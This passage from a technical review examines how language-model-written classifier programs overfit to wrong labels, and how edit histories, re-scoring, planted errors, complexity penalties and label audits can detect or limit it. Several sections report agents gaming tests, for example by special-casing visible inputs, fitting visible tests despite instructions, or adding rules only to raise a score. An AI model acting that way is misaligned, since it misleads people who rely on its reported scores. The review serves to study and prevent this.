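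Even that comparison needs care, because code written by agents tends to grow anyway. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of such code, describes a benchmark called SlopCodeBench, in which agents repeatedly extend their own solutions. In most runs, the code became wordier and its structure worse, without any wrong labels to cause it. Telling the agents to write good code improved their initial code but did not slow the decline.

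### Edits and private re-scoring in evolutionary agents

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) is the most detailed study of such histories. It recorded 121 runs of four evolutionary coding agents, with 100 rounds per run and 10,672 programs in total. These agents keep a collection of programs, have a language model write variations on them, and use a score to choose which to develop further. The tasks were mathematical constructions and programming contest problems, so the study measures overfitting to a scoring program and not to wrong labels.

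Pelleriti and colleagues sorted every edit into one or more of nine types:

| Type | What changes |
|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | Only numbers or settings |
| Local refinement | Details inside an existing routine |
| Composition | A new branch, phase or operation joins the existing code |
| Architectural change | A different approach replaces a central part |
| Pruning | Part of the program goes |
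| Bug fix | A hidden defect, such as a missing check |
| Efficiency | Same behaviour at lower cost |
| Refactor | Same behaviour, reorganised code |
| External dependency | An imported library comes or goes |

A language model sorted the edits by type. On a sample of 200 edits, it chose exactly the same set of types as a human annotator 74.5% of the time. Hyperparameter tuning was the most common type, but other types were more likely to accompany a better score. The odds of an improvement were 3.58 times as high for edits involving an external dependency, 1.61 times for efficiency edits and 1.55 times for architectural edits. The external dependency figure is the least reliable because it is based on 104 edits and the model and the human agreed poorly on that type.

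The scheme describes the form of an edit but not the reason for it. A condition that handles a special case would usually count as composition, but so would one that adds a missing part of the definition. Someone adapting the scheme to classifier programs would need to record whether the definition supports each new condition.

To separate real gains from overfitting, Pelleriti and colleagues went back to the contest runs and took every program that had set a new best on the public test cases. They scored these programs again on the private cases that the contest organiser, AtCoder, uses for its final judging. They then compared the change from the starting program to the final best one, in AtCoder's rating points:

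| System | Runs scored | Public and private both rose | Private fell by up to 200 | Private fell by more than 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The private score fell in 9 of 30 runs while the public score rose, and in 12 others the private score did not change. Pelleriti and colleagues write that two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, but by these counts three did. Only three of the losses are large, and some are just one or three points. On one problem, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve both improved their public scores, but OpenEvolve's private score rose by 1,606 points while ShinkaEvolve's fell by 1,610.

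Code size would have been a poor way to detect these failures. The typical best program ended at about its starting length in the contest runs, while in the mathematical runs it grew by a third and had 70% more numerical constants. A program can overfit by changing a constant without adding a line, so a classifier's history should also mark revisions that change a threshold while validation F1 stays flat.

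Private re-scoring also works for classifier programs if someone has kept the old versions and some unused labels. But a good private score can't rule out a shortcut. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 150 coding runs that took a shortcut, such as special-casing the visible inputs, and still passed the hidden tests.

### Keeping every version and the model's reasons

Version control software records each change to a set of files, so anyone can later see when a line was added. Mungall and colleagues used git, a common version control system, and saved each revision of every program as a separate commit. Each commit includes the model's written reasoning and, after the first attempt, the feedback it had received. A reviewer who finds a strange condition can look up the commit that added it and see which misclassified molecules the model had been shown. The minimum chain length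 for fatty acids was traced to one missing label in this way.

A model's stated reasoning often shows that it added a rule to raise the score. In the final cation program, the model introduced its new rules with the words "To improve the F1 score we". Reviewers can easily search hundreds of programs for phrases like this or "ad hoc". Finding no such phrase is weaker evidence than finding one, because a model can give a plausible chemical reason for a rule it added only to raise the score.

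*Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) reports that models adjusted their code to fit tests they could see, even when told not to use them. The code sometimes included pieces of the tests. In one task, the model wrote four separate functions when it could not see the tests and a single block when it could.

A full history also shows what the model deleted. Pelleriti and colleagues found that in the median run, about 30% of added lines were exact copies of lines removed earlier in the same lineage, typically five rounds before. In a classifier program, a condition that keeps coming back may mean that the same few examples keep returning in the feedback. The labels on those examples would be worth checking.

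Saved prompts let researchers repeat a single revision. Pelleriti and colleagues reran the prompts for 36 revisions that had set a new best score, ten times each. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs recovered a median of 76% of the original score.

The same method could test whether a particular label caused a particular condition. A reviewer would run the saved prompt ten times unchanged and ten times with the suspect molecule left out of the feedback. If eight programs from the unchanged prompt reject that molecule and only one of the others does, the label is very probably the cause. The reviewer would have to compare the programs' results rather than their code, because the wording of the code will differ every time. Mungall and colleagues saved what is needed for this test but did not run it.

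### Reading the program's own explanations

When a program returns a reason with each answer, a reviewer can find a bad rule without reading the code, as happened with the rule setting a minimum chain length for fatty acids.

A reviewer can search for such cases systematically by running the program on a large set of examples and grouping the results by explanation, ignoring numbers that vary between molecules. An explanation that appears only a few times suggests a narrow condition. One that mentions a property missing from the definition suggests an unsupported condition, however often it appears. The examples do not need labels, so this also works on molecules from outside the database. A few textbook members of the class are especially useful, because any rejection among them needs a good reason.

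Explanations can be inaccurate or incomplete. Each one is a string that the model wrote beside a branch of the code, and nothing forces it to match what the branch does. A program that accepts a molecule through a special exception can still return "fits the definition". Most of these programs also stop at the first rule a molecule fails, so a molecule with two disqualifying features gets only one explanation, and a bad rule near the end of the program may go unnoticed because a good one rejects the molecule first. Disabling the earlier rule, as in the removal test, shows whether the later one would also reject the molecule.

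An explanation can also be accurate without settling whether a rule belongs in the program. The 12-carbon minimum was stated plainly in the wax ester program, but chemists could reasonably disagree about whether it should have been there.

### Planting known errors

All of these checks look for damage after the fact. A planted-error test measures how readily a given revision loop reproduces wrong labels in the first place. It is a simpler version of the experiment proposed above for measuring the harm from known label errors, and nobody appears to have run it on classifier programs either:

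1. Choose a class whose training labels an expert has checked.
2. Change a few of the labels at random and record which ones.
3. Run the whole loop from the beginning.
4. Count how many of the changed labels the final program reproduces, and compare this with its error rate on similar examples whose labels stayed the same.

Suppose the training set has 100 checked members, and the tester relabels ten of them as non-members. The final program rejects six of those ten and nine of the other 90. Its error rate on the untouched members is 10%, so it would probably have rejected one of the ten anyway. The other five rejections are the estimated effect of the planted errors. If the 15 rejections were spread at random over the 100 members, the chance of six or more falling on the relabelled ones would be about 0.06%.

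The stopping rule can make the results of this test look better than they should. With ten members relabelled, a correct program has 90 true positives and 10 false positives, for an F1 of 0.95. LEIA would accept it immediately under either of its thresholds, so the model would never see a planted error. At the ordinary threshold of 0.8, LEIA would revise a correct program only if at least 34 of the 100 members were relabelled. To learn how the model revises when it sees wrong labels, the tester has to force a fixed number of revisions.

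If the planted error is systematic, the tester also needs a second set of runs with the original labels. For example, if the tester relabels the ten lightest members, the other 90 are no longer a fair comparison, because the program might misclassify light molecules more often anyway. The second set of runs would show how many of the ten the program rejects without the planted error. In both versions of the test, the resulting programs are for measurement only.

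Adding wrong labels on purpose is an old way to test rule learners. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017) varied the share of mislabelled examples given to a system that learns logical rules without a language model. The system's test error rose gradually as that share increased, while a traditional rule learner's test error jumped as soon as one training label was wrong.

*Patterns Over Principles* reports the closest test with language models. The models received ten input-output examples, up to three of them wrong, and a warning that some might be wrong. They then wrote a Python function to reproduce the underlying rule. With three wrong examples, GPT-4o's success rate on list-processing functions fell from 39.9% to 26.1%, but with one wrong example, its rate on a simple letter-shifting cipher rose from 68.3% to 75.3%.

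Totals like these can hide changes in which tasks a model solves. On another cipher, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved 65 of 100 tasks both with and without a wrong example, but it solved 15 tasks only with clean examples and 15 others only with the wrong one included. Some of this difference is presumably ordinary variation between runs, but it is still a good reason to compare results task by task.

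A function counted as correct in these experiments only if it gave the right output for all ten clean test inputs. When a function failed, the score did not show whether the model had copied the planted error or misunderstood the rule. Running each function again on the wrong examples the model had seen would show which had happened, without further calls to a language model.

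## Limits on program complexity and on which revisions are kept

Removal tests and planted errors detect overfitting after the model has written the code. A revision loop can also prevent some overfitting by penalizing added code or by being selective about which revisions it keeps. Both approaches can work against random label errors, but a simple calculation shows why they do much less against systematic ones.

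### The cost of a condition in bits

A parsimony check is any rule that makes added code earn its place. The most principled version is minimum description length, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978. Imagine sending the labels of a dataset to someone who already has the examples. The sender can transmit a program, followed by a list of the examples on which the program and the labels disagree. The best program is the one that makes the whole message shortest:

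total bits = bits for the program + bits for the list of exceptions

Identifying one example out of 1,000 takes log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits, so each exception takes about 10 bits. Suppose a test in the program specifies one of 256 properties (8 bits), one of 4 comparisons (2 bits) and one of 1,024 values (10 bits). A condition made of three such tests takes 60 bits, so it saves bits only if it corrects more than six labels, after subtracting any it breaks.

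Conditions written for isolated random errors fail this test. For example, if a database mistakenly omits undecane from its list of alkanes, a program can match the error by rejecting molecules with exactly 11 carbons. That condition adds 20 bits to the program but removes only one 10-bit exception. Rewriting the condition will rarely make it short enough, because singling out an arbitrary example among 1,000 takes about 10 bits on average in any language.

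When label errors are systematic, however, minimum description length can select the wrong program, because the shortest description of the labels includes their regular mistakes. In the earlier example with 10,000 training examples, the model added a condition that reproduced 400 label errors with a common pattern. The correct program lacks this condition and has to list 400 more exceptions, each of which takes 13.3 bits in a dataset of that size. The condition therefore saves about 5,300 bits, and it would still shorten the total description if it were dozens of times longer than 60 bits.

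The number of bits needed for each exception depends on how the sender encodes the list. The order of the exceptions carries no information, so k of them need only log₂ C(1,000, k) bits. Fifty exceptions then take 282 bits instead of 498, and a 60-bit condition has to correct at least 14 of the 50 to shorten the total message. This minimum rises as the labels get noisier, which is desirable.

The sender can also list false positives and false negatives separately. The early fatty acid programs accepted L-isoleucic acid, which ChEBI had failed to list as a fatty acid. Identifying it among all 142,000 or so training structures takes 17 bits, but only 5.6 among 48 accepted molecules. Under either scheme, adding a 20-bit minimum chain length to the program would make the total message longer if it saved the sender from listing only that molecule.

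The same arithmetic also excludes conditions that belong to the definition but matter for only two or three training examples. One remedy is to penalize a condition less when the definition supports it. If a language model given only the written definition would include a condition with probability 1/16, the penalty is −log₂(1/16), or 4 bits. In a program that identifies alkanes, a rule excluding rings would add almost no penalty, while a rule excluding molecules with 11 carbons would add a very large one.

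### Pruning, and losses that fit the errors

Rule learners used such checks long before language models could write code. William Cohen's RIPPER, a 1995 predecessor of SLIPPER, combines several:

1. It adds conditions to a rule, using two thirds of the remaining training data, until the rule covers no labelled non-members there.
2. It deletes conditions from the end of the rule to maximise (p − n)/(p + n) on the other third, where p and n are the labelled members and non-members that the rule covers.
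3. It sets aside the examples that the rule covers and starts another rule. It stops when the total description length is more than 64 bits above the shortest so far, or when a new rule is wrong too often.
4. It then tries replacements for each rule and deletes rules that make the description longer.

Step 2 removes many conditions that were added to fit random errors. The error that led to such a condition is not in the pruning data. The condition mostly excludes correctly labelled members of the class there, so deleting it raises the measure. A condition that fits a systematic error stays, because the error appears in both parts of the data. A minimum coverage requirement, which deletes any rule that applies to fewer than, say, five examples, is simpler but less selective. Weiss and Hirsh's results on narrow rules are a reason not to set the minimum high.

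Shivam Handa and Martin Rinard applied a similar trade-off to program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that fits given inputs and outputs. In 2020 they searched a small language for text-processing programs, weighing a penalty for wrong outputs against a penalty for complexity. They sometimes recovered the correct program even though every example contained an error, because an output with one wrong character still contains much of the correct output. A wrong class label contains no such partial information. The lesson from their later work, that the penalty for wrong outputs should match how the errors arise, does apply to class labels.

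Suppose a database omits 30% of the true members of a class but wrongly lists only 0.1% of non-members. The natural penalty for a label is −log₂ of its probability given the program's answer. Excluding an unlisted member then reduces the total penalty by only 1.7 bits, because omissions are common, while excluding a listed member increases it by 9.5. The invented program fitted to systematic omissions excluded 25 unlisted members and 5 listed ones, which would reduce the penalty by 43 bits and increase it by 47. The condition that excludes them would therefore add about 4 bits overall, even before any penalty for the length of its code.

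This offers real but limited protection against a systematic error. The method would accept a 60-bit condition that excluded only unlisted members once the condition covered 35 of them. The method also needs an estimate of how often the database omits members, which the labels alone cannot provide.

### When a strict threshold excludes correct rules

Another common check is a minimum confidence, which requires a rule to agree with at least a given share of the labels it covers. In *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026) show how this check can fail for rules that decide which requests for files and other resources to grant. An algorithm, not a language model, finds these rules by enumerating combinations of conditions.

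If a random fraction ε of the labels is wrong, a perfectly correct rule has an expected confidence of 1 − ε. For a threshold θ above that, the chance that a correct rule covering n records passes is at most

exp(−2n(θ − (1 − ε))²)

If 15% of labels are wrong and a rule must agree with at least 90% of the labels to be kept, a correct rule has a 19% chance of passing when it covers 36 records, 2.5% when it covers 200 and 0.0002% when it covers 1,000. The threshold therefore removes the correct rules that cover the most records and keeps a few narrow ones by chance. Collecting more data makes this worse because each rule then covers more records. A revision loop with a high target score has a similar problem, because a correct program may be unable to reach the target while a program with special cases can.

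The formula assumes independent errors. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati tested 400 correct rules after corrupting about 15% of the labels in several ways. With independent errors, 7% of the rules passed the 0.90 threshold, compared with 16% when errors depended on attributes of the request and 30% when they came in clusters. With the most extreme clustering, 73% passed, presumably because the errors fell in a few places and didn't affect most rules.

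Limiting the number of rules can also fail. The researchers kept the top 100, 300 or 1,000 rules for each of four policies that granted only 2 to 5.5% of requests. When they ranked rules by how many records each covered, all 12 sets contained only refusal rules. In one policy, the typical refusal rule covered 800 records and the typical permission rule covered 11. Ranking the two kinds separately avoided the problem in every case. A chemical class with 70 members among 142,000 structures is even rarer than the granted requests, so a check that favours broad conditions could easily leave a program that rejects everything.

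### How far mined rules damp label noise

The same study compared mined rules with gradient-boosted trees, a standard statistical learner, after training both on the same 12,000 noisy records. It scored both against correct labels, using only the requests where the matching rules agreed. The table gives the rules' error rate minus the trees', in percentage points, so a negative number means the rules made fewer errors.

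| Wrong training labels | Difference in wrongly refused requests | Difference in wrongly granted requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| 2% | −1.7 | −4.3 |
| 5% | −2.3 | −6.9 |
| 10% | −3.1 | −10.0 |
| 15% | −2.8 | −12.1 |
| 25% | −0.9 | −6.6 |

A rule that covers many records averages out scattered errors, while the trees can fit them. The rules were better on both measures from 2% to 15% noise. At 25%, the noise had damaged the rules too, and the difference in wrong refusals was no longer distinguishable from zero.

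This advantage held for only one of four ways of setting up the trees. When Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati tuned the trees' cut-off for granting a request, the trees wrongly granted requests at a rate about 3 percentage points lower than the rules. On a second policy, with 15% noise, the rules wrongly refused requests at a rate 35 points higher than the trees. The experiment used known errors and correct test labels, and it does show that broad rules can reduce the effect of random noise. But this comparison did not include systematic errors, and no model revised the rules in response to individual mistakes.

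### Gates and saved versions

Instead of charging for code, a system can test each addition against held-out labels. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoPool*, have a language model write many small classifiers, each of which labels a text or abstains. At the end of each round, a fixed gate removes a classifier for any of three reasons:

- It is not viable, because its precision on the validation set is too low or it applies too rarely.
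- It adds no diversity, because it applies to nearly the same texts as an existing classifier.
- It makes no useful contribution, because the whole collection scores better on the validation set without it.

The contribution test applies only to new classifiers, and it keeps them unless there is evidence for removing them. A new classifier that changes nothing stays, so the test is weaker than a rule that keeps code only if it helps.

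When EvoPool's classifiers were combined by majority vote, removing the gate lowered F1 from 0.479 to 0.439 on a task about chemicals and proteins, and from 0.670 to 0.557 on fact-checking. But EvoPool normally combines the votes using a statistical model that also uses the text, and in that setup removing the gate changed F1 by less than 0.001, presumably because the model can give a bad classifier little weight. Ordinary classifier code has no such model, so the majority-vote results are probably more relevant to it, although each figure comes from a single run.

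Xu, Zhang and colleagues prove that every removal under the contribution test raises the validation score. A higher validation score does not guarantee better results on new texts, especially as the same validation labels also train the model that combines the votes. The final F1 on a set of medical abstracts was 0.81 on validation data and 0.54 on test data, and on drug interactions it was 0.58 and 0.45. The researchers did not measure how many validation labels were wrong, but a test that uses those labels would not catch a systematic error in them.

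Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Heuristic Learning*, take a more permissive approach to programs that make yes-or-no predictions from patient records. Their system saves every version that runs, even if it is worse than the one before. At the end, it picks the version with the best validation score on the most important measure. If versions tie exactly, it compares them on the second measure, and so on down the list. According to the paper's description of the method, the model never receives validation scores.

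In one run on hospital data, the first program flagged almost every patient, catching 95% of the positive cases but correctly clearing only 15% of the negative ones. After nine small revisions, the balance between the two was much better, and the system selected that version. Because the system saves every version, a program can get worse for a round or two before it improves, and the last version is not selected by default.

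Code size could be one of the measures in the ordered list, but it would rarely affect the choice because exact ties on a score are uncommon. Researchers who prune decision trees sometimes treat all versions within one standard error of the best score as tied, then take the simplest. With 1,000 validation patients and a best accuracy of 70%, one standard error is 1.4 percentage points, so code size would decide among all versions within 1.4 points of the best.

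The system also shows the model a sample of training patients whom the previous version classified correctly and the new one does not, with instructions to fix these errors first and to make only small edits to thresholds, weights or conditions. This should help when a special-case condition excludes correctly labelled examples along with a mislabelled one.

But "correctly" here means in agreement with the labels. If a model deleted the condition that accepts membrane lipids as cations, the feedback would list every mislabelled lipid as a newly broken case to repair first. The feedback therefore discourages the model from adding a bad condition that breaks other labels, but also from removing a bad condition that fits many wrong labels.

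Xu, Yang and colleagues did not test the selection rule or the broken-case feedback separately, but they did vary the information the model received before writing its first program. With few training patients, results varied more between runs if the model had not first written down what it knew about each medical variable. They think rules based on sparse data alone are more likely to encode local noise. If so, background knowledge acts as a kind of parsimony check, much like a complexity penalty that is smaller for conditions the definition supports.

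### Error control when a benchmark is reused

A system that tests revisions on the same validation set for a hundred rounds will eventually accept one that passed by luck. Sun and colleagues designed REUSE to keep this risk below a chosen level over a whole run. The model has unrestricted access to separate development data, but the only information it gets from the evaluation set is which candidate, if any, the system adopted.

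To compare a candidate with the current program, REUSE looks only at evaluation examples that one of them gets right and the other gets wrong. If the candidate is no better, it should win at most half of these on average, which gives an ordinary p-value. The allowed error for each comparison in round t, after p earlier adoptions and with K candidates per round, is

δ = α / [t(t + 1) · (p + 1)(p + 2) · C(t − 1, p) · K^(p+1)]

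where α is the allowed chance of any false adoption in the entire run. The last two factors cover every sequence of adoptions that could have led to this point, and every candidate in the current round. Part of δ goes to the comparison itself and the rest to an estimate of how much the program has improved.

Suppose α is 5%, there are eight candidates per round and half of δ goes to the comparison. If a candidate and the current program differ on 40 examples, the candidate has to win 31 of them in the first round, compared with 26 under an ordinary 5% test. By round 100, after three adoptions, winning all 40 would not be enough. The candidate would need at least 53 wins without a loss, which is impossible in a class with a dozen validation examples.

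With 2,000 evaluation examples, REUSE adopted an average of 3.2 changes per run, compared with 13.0 for the system that always took the largest measured gain. The final improvements were almost the same, 7.02 and 7.04 percentage points, so most of the 13 changes were evidently unnecessary. Dividing the error allowance equally among all possible comparisons was too strict and produced an improvement of only 2.35 points. REUSE does better partly because it is more lenient in early rounds, when large improvements are easier to find.

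These experiments added no label noise. If a random fraction h of evaluation labels is wrong, the measured improvement is the true improvement multiplied by 1 − 2h. At 15% noise, a gain of 2 points is measured as 1.4, and REUSE needs about twice as many examples to detect it. If the evaluation labels contain a systematic error, REUSE could also adopt a condition that reproduces the error and certify that condition as an improvement.

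### Averaging independently written programs

Writing several programs from the same prompt and combining their answers can also limit the influence of one bad condition. ExecJudges averages the grades of three programs and rounds down. Agichtein and colleagues compared this with using only the first, again measuring agreement with human assessors by Krippendorff's alpha.

| Search topics from | One program | Three programs |
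|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.589 | 0.613 |
| 2020 | 0.442 | 0.483 |
| 2021 | 0.632 | 0.653 |

Only the 2019 difference was statistically significant. The first program may also have scored unusually high or low by chance, so the researchers averaged over different choices of program. On average, using three programs instead of one added between 0.016 and 0.031. Most of that gain came from the second program, and programs beyond the third added very little.

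The programs in this comparison had not seen any labels for the topics they graded, so the gain comes from cancelling the programs' own mistakes and does not show how averaging affects errors learned from wrong labels. That effect would depend on how often separate runs copy the same wrong label. If three programs each independently copy a particular wrong label 20% of the time, their majority vote copies it 10% of the time. If they each copy it 90% of the time, the vote copies it 97% of the time. Averaging would therefore suppress odd special cases that few runs learn and reinforce systematic errors that nearly all runs learn.

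ExecJudges shows that averaging does not remove a bias the programs share. Programs for the 2021 topics tended to grade too high, so rounding the average down helped. On a collection of articles about COVID-19, they tended to grade too low, and rounding down gave an alpha of 0.508, whereas rounding to the nearest grade would have given 0.576. Disagreement among the programs was also not a useful warning, because the share of documents on which they disagreed had no significant correlation with how well they graded a topic on the COVID-19 collection and two others.

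### Complex programs that generalise well

In C3PO, o3-mini had both the most complex code and the best F1, which is some evidence against the idea that extra code usually hurts performance on new data. But this comparison is between models, and o3-mini's higher F1 may come from better chemistry knowledge. The comparison does not show whether removing some conditions from o3-mini's programs would have made them better or worse.

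Seleznyov, Korbut and colleagues (2026) report a clearer case in *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods*. They had language models write programs that use another model's internal signals to estimate whether a short factual claim is false. The prompt allowed at most three features. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120B complied, while Claude models ignored the limit and used 10 to 30. The search scored candidates on one dataset, and the researchers then tested the best programs on that dataset and eight new ones. The Claude programs generalised better. The best program was essentially a weighted sum of 36 features, none of which dominated.

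Again, the longer programs came from different models. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 reliably gained from more complexity, and Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5. Seleznyov and colleagues suggest that a model's background knowledge and selection among whole programs may together limit overfitting, even without a limit on program size. They did not test this by enforcing different size limits on the same model.

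The extra features helped on new claim-checking datasets but not on a related task, ranking longer answers by how far to trust them. On that task, the program that had been best at checking claims scored 54.3, while sequence probability, the simple measure from which the search had started, scored 54.4.

A weighted sum of 36 features is also complex in a different way from 36 special cases. Each feature slightly shifts the scores of many claims, so it cannot easily single out one mislabelled claim. An exception for one manganese ion adds less code than a set of useful features, but it only matches one label. A cap on total length would favour the exception, whereas a penalty for each condition, weighed against the number of labels it corrects, would remove it.

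## Checking labels and letting the model question them

Unlike limits on code size, a label audit corrects wrong labels, by having a person review selected labels or by checking them against an independent source. Rechecking every entry in a database like ChEBI would take years, so the audit has to select labels that are likely to be wrong.

### Auditing labels before the program fits them

A short program that follows the definition of the class can do the picking:

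1. Write the program from the definition alone, before any revision, and run it on all the training examples.
2. List the examples on which the program and the label disagree, and group them by the explanation the program gives.
3. Rank the list. Large groups come first, since they may share one systematic error, followed by examples that the definition settles most clearly.
4. Mix in some examples on which the program and the label agree. Give the reviewer the definition and the example, but neither the label nor the program's answer.
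5. Correct the labels that the reviewer rejects. If the definition doesn't settle a case, leave that example out of both the feedback and the score.
6. Start the revision loop again from a new program, because the old one may contain conditions that fit the old labels.

The order matters because a classifier that has learned the wrong labels is little help in finding them. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained neural networks on two image datasets with about 40% wrong labels until the networks reproduced nearly all of the wrong labels. Comparing predictions with labels then exposed at most 1% of the wrong labels. Earlier in training, the networks' outputs had separated wrong labels from right ones fairly well. Similarly, the first cation program disagreed with ChEBI's charge errors, but the final one reproduced many of them.

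*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) tested mechanical checks on mathematical statements translated into a formal language. In one dataset, a numerical check flagged 41 translations that were labelled correct, and experts found defects in all 41. In another, 8 of 12 flagged statements had defects, and the four false alarms came from mistakes in connecting the checker to that project's data.

This kind of audit needs a first program that is already fairly accurate. For terpenoids, which no program can identify reliably from structure alone, the list would be mostly the program's own mistakes. Mungall and colleagues suggest starting with the highest-scoring programs. Curators would investigate each conflict using their own knowledge or another classifier, then correct either the database or the program. Programs that the curators came to trust could eventually run without review.

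### A review budget

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples, and 500 of them, scattered at random, have wrong labels. A reviewer who needs five minutes per example can check 240 examples in the 20 hours available. The table shows how many wrong labels the reviewer should find if the list isn't ranked.

| Source of the 240 examples | Wrong labels found | Labels still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The whole dataset | 12 | 4.9% |
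| Disagreements with a program that errs on 20% | 42 | 4.6% |
| Disagreements with a program that errs on 5% | 120 | 3.8% |
| Disagreements with a program that errs on 1% | 201 | 3.0% |

With the 5% program, each correction takes 10 minutes of review, compared with 100 minutes when sampling from the whole dataset. Reviewing all 950 disagreements would take 79 hours and expose 475 of the 500 wrong labels. Having a second person check every decision would double the review time.

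These numbers assume that the program has not learned the labels' mistakes. In an earlier example, a model revised the 1% program by adding a condition that reproduced 400 label errors with a common pattern. An audit after that revision would have just 190 disagreements to review, but could find only 95 of the 500 wrong labels.

Reviewing some of the examples on which the program and the label agree gives a rough check on what the audit misses. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) did this for emotion labels, mixing 60 unflagged texts with 180 flagged ones and hiding the audit scores from the language model that reviewed them. But even if a reviewer found no errors among 60 randomly chosen unflagged texts, up to 4.9% of the unflagged labels could still be wrong (with 95% confidence). In the example with the 5% program, that would be about 440 labels, although the true number is 25.

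### Who decides

In the largest recent audit, people checked every label in a collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, such as letters, memos and invoices (Larson and Leach, 2026, *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*). The categories had no written definitions, so Larson and Leach wrote them first. Seven student volunteers then spent about two years marking each label as right, wrong or unsure, and the project lead reviewed every label they did not mark as right.

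About 10.5% of the labels were wrong. In half of these cases no category fitted the page, so the team could only remove it. On a sample of 1,500 pages, the annotators' agreement was 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so even careful reviewers will add some errors.

Every model that Larson and Leach retrained on the corrected labels did better on documents from other sources, by 1.6 to 9.6 percentage points when averaged over categories. The models were conventional classifiers, not programs written by a language model, but the result is direct evidence that correcting training labels can help on new data.

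Language models can reduce the number of labels that people need to review. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) studied sentences translated into formal logic. In one dataset, FOLIO, 42.5% of the translations were wrong. When reviewers started with the translations that a model had rejected, accuracy reached 90% after they had reviewed fewer than 20% of the items. Unguided review would have needed over 76%. Reviewing a fifth of the items can correct at most 20 of the 42.5 percentage points of error, so the model's own replacement translations must have provided many of the other corrections.

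Using models as the final judges is riskier, because they apply different standards. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of human judgements about which of two chatbot answers is better. One model confirmed 191 errors among 450 flagged pairs. At least two of three models confirmed 118, and all three confirmed only 38.

### Telling the model that labels may be wrong

A much cheaper idea is to warn the model. Mungall and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a run they called "use-the-force". The prompt told the model not to assume that all the examples were correct and to trust its own judgement when they looked wrong. They hoped that this would prevent overfitting to ChEBI's errors, but they describe the effect as largely detrimental. These are the scores on the test set:

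| Prompt | Macro F1 | Macro recall | Micro F1 | Micro precision | Micro recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.231 | 0.366 | 0.174 | 0.104 | 0.532 |
| With the warning | 0.117 | 0.237 | 0.166 | 0.094 | 0.699 |

Macro F1 fell by half. Micro F1 barely changed, even though the second set of programs accepted about 45% more molecules in total and found more of the labelled members, while average recall per class fell.

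The test labels contained the same kinds of error as the training labels, so a program could lose points either because the model ignored correct labels and wrote a worse program, or because it rightly ignored wrong labels and wrote a better one, as happened with the first cation program. Nobody has rescored the two sets of programs on corrected labels, so the size of each effect is unknown. The comparison also covers only one older model, with one run per prompt.

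The warning also left the rest of the loop unchanged. LEIA still scored each program against every label, so if the model correctly treated a label as wrong, LEIA would report the same molecule as an error again in the next round.

### Letting a model set examples aside

*AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Meta that lets a model remove labels. The system improves the prompt of a language model that judges code changes, rather than revising a classifier program. The labels come from what happened to each change, such as whether it passed its tests or whether the team merged or abandoned it.

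Before revision begins, a second model, called the teacher, examines each training example and its label. If it can explain the label from the information that the judge will have, it keeps the example and records the explanation. If not, it sets the example aside. It may also correct a label but rarely does.

Shahidi and colleagues tested the teacher by randomly flipping 25% of the labels in two datasets. The first contained 185 code changes meant to make software faster, labeled "pass" if the team had merged them and "fail" if it had abandoned them. The second contained 127 changes whose failures showed up only in hidden tests.

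| | Merged or abandoned | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels before | 24.9% | 25.2% |
| Wrong labels after | 20.4% | 14.0% |
| Passes mislabelled "fail" that the teacher set aside | 13 of 24 | 19 of 21 |
| Genuine "fail" labels that it set aside | 16 of 73 | 20 of 27 |
| Failures mislabelled "pass" that it kept | 19 of 22 | 10 of 11 |

In the first dataset, the teacher did better than chance. Removing the same number of "pass" and "fail" labels at random would have left the noise at 24.9%. Still, the teacher removed 16 genuine failures along with 13 false ones.

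The larger reduction in the second dataset is less impressive, because dropping every "fail" label would have left 11 wrong labels out of 79, or 13.9%, without a teacher. It would also have left nothing to learn from, since a judge that approved everything would agree with every remaining label.

The teacher missed most of the failures labelled "pass" in both datasets, partly because its prompt told it to favour keeping good changes. Shahidi and colleagues say other users could change that preference. But a failure that looks like a success is hard to spot from the code alone. Two teams of engineers reviewed 25 of the hidden-test failures that the teacher had set aside, without knowing the outcome, and one team missed 23 while the other missed 22. Human reviewers don't help much unless they have information that the program lacks, such as a test result or a laboratory measurement.

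The same method could work in a loop like LEIA, but the model that writes the program should not decide which labels to drop, because it could discard every molecule its program gets wrong and reach a perfect score. AutoRefine avoids this by having the teacher finish before revision starts and by never removing examples from the validation set.

### Letting the agent contest a verdict

*Self-Evolving Static Analysis via LLM Pseudo-Labeling* (Melo, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can argue against individual pieces of feedback. The agent writes search rules that find security flaws in software. The rules are ordinary code and run without a language model, so they are a kind of classifier program. The agent never sees a correct label. Instead, a second model, the critic, reviews what the rules flag and opens a ticket for each suspected false alarm or missed flaw.

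The agent can respond to a ticket by changing the rule or by contesting the critic's verdict. If the agent contests the verdict, the critic reviews the case again and withdraws its objection only if it accepts the argument. In one case, the critic judged a login cookie made from 32 random bytes to be safe. The agent replied that Python's ordinary random number generator is predictable, and the critic changed its verdict. The system stores and reuses verdicts, so an uncontested mistake can affect many later revisions.

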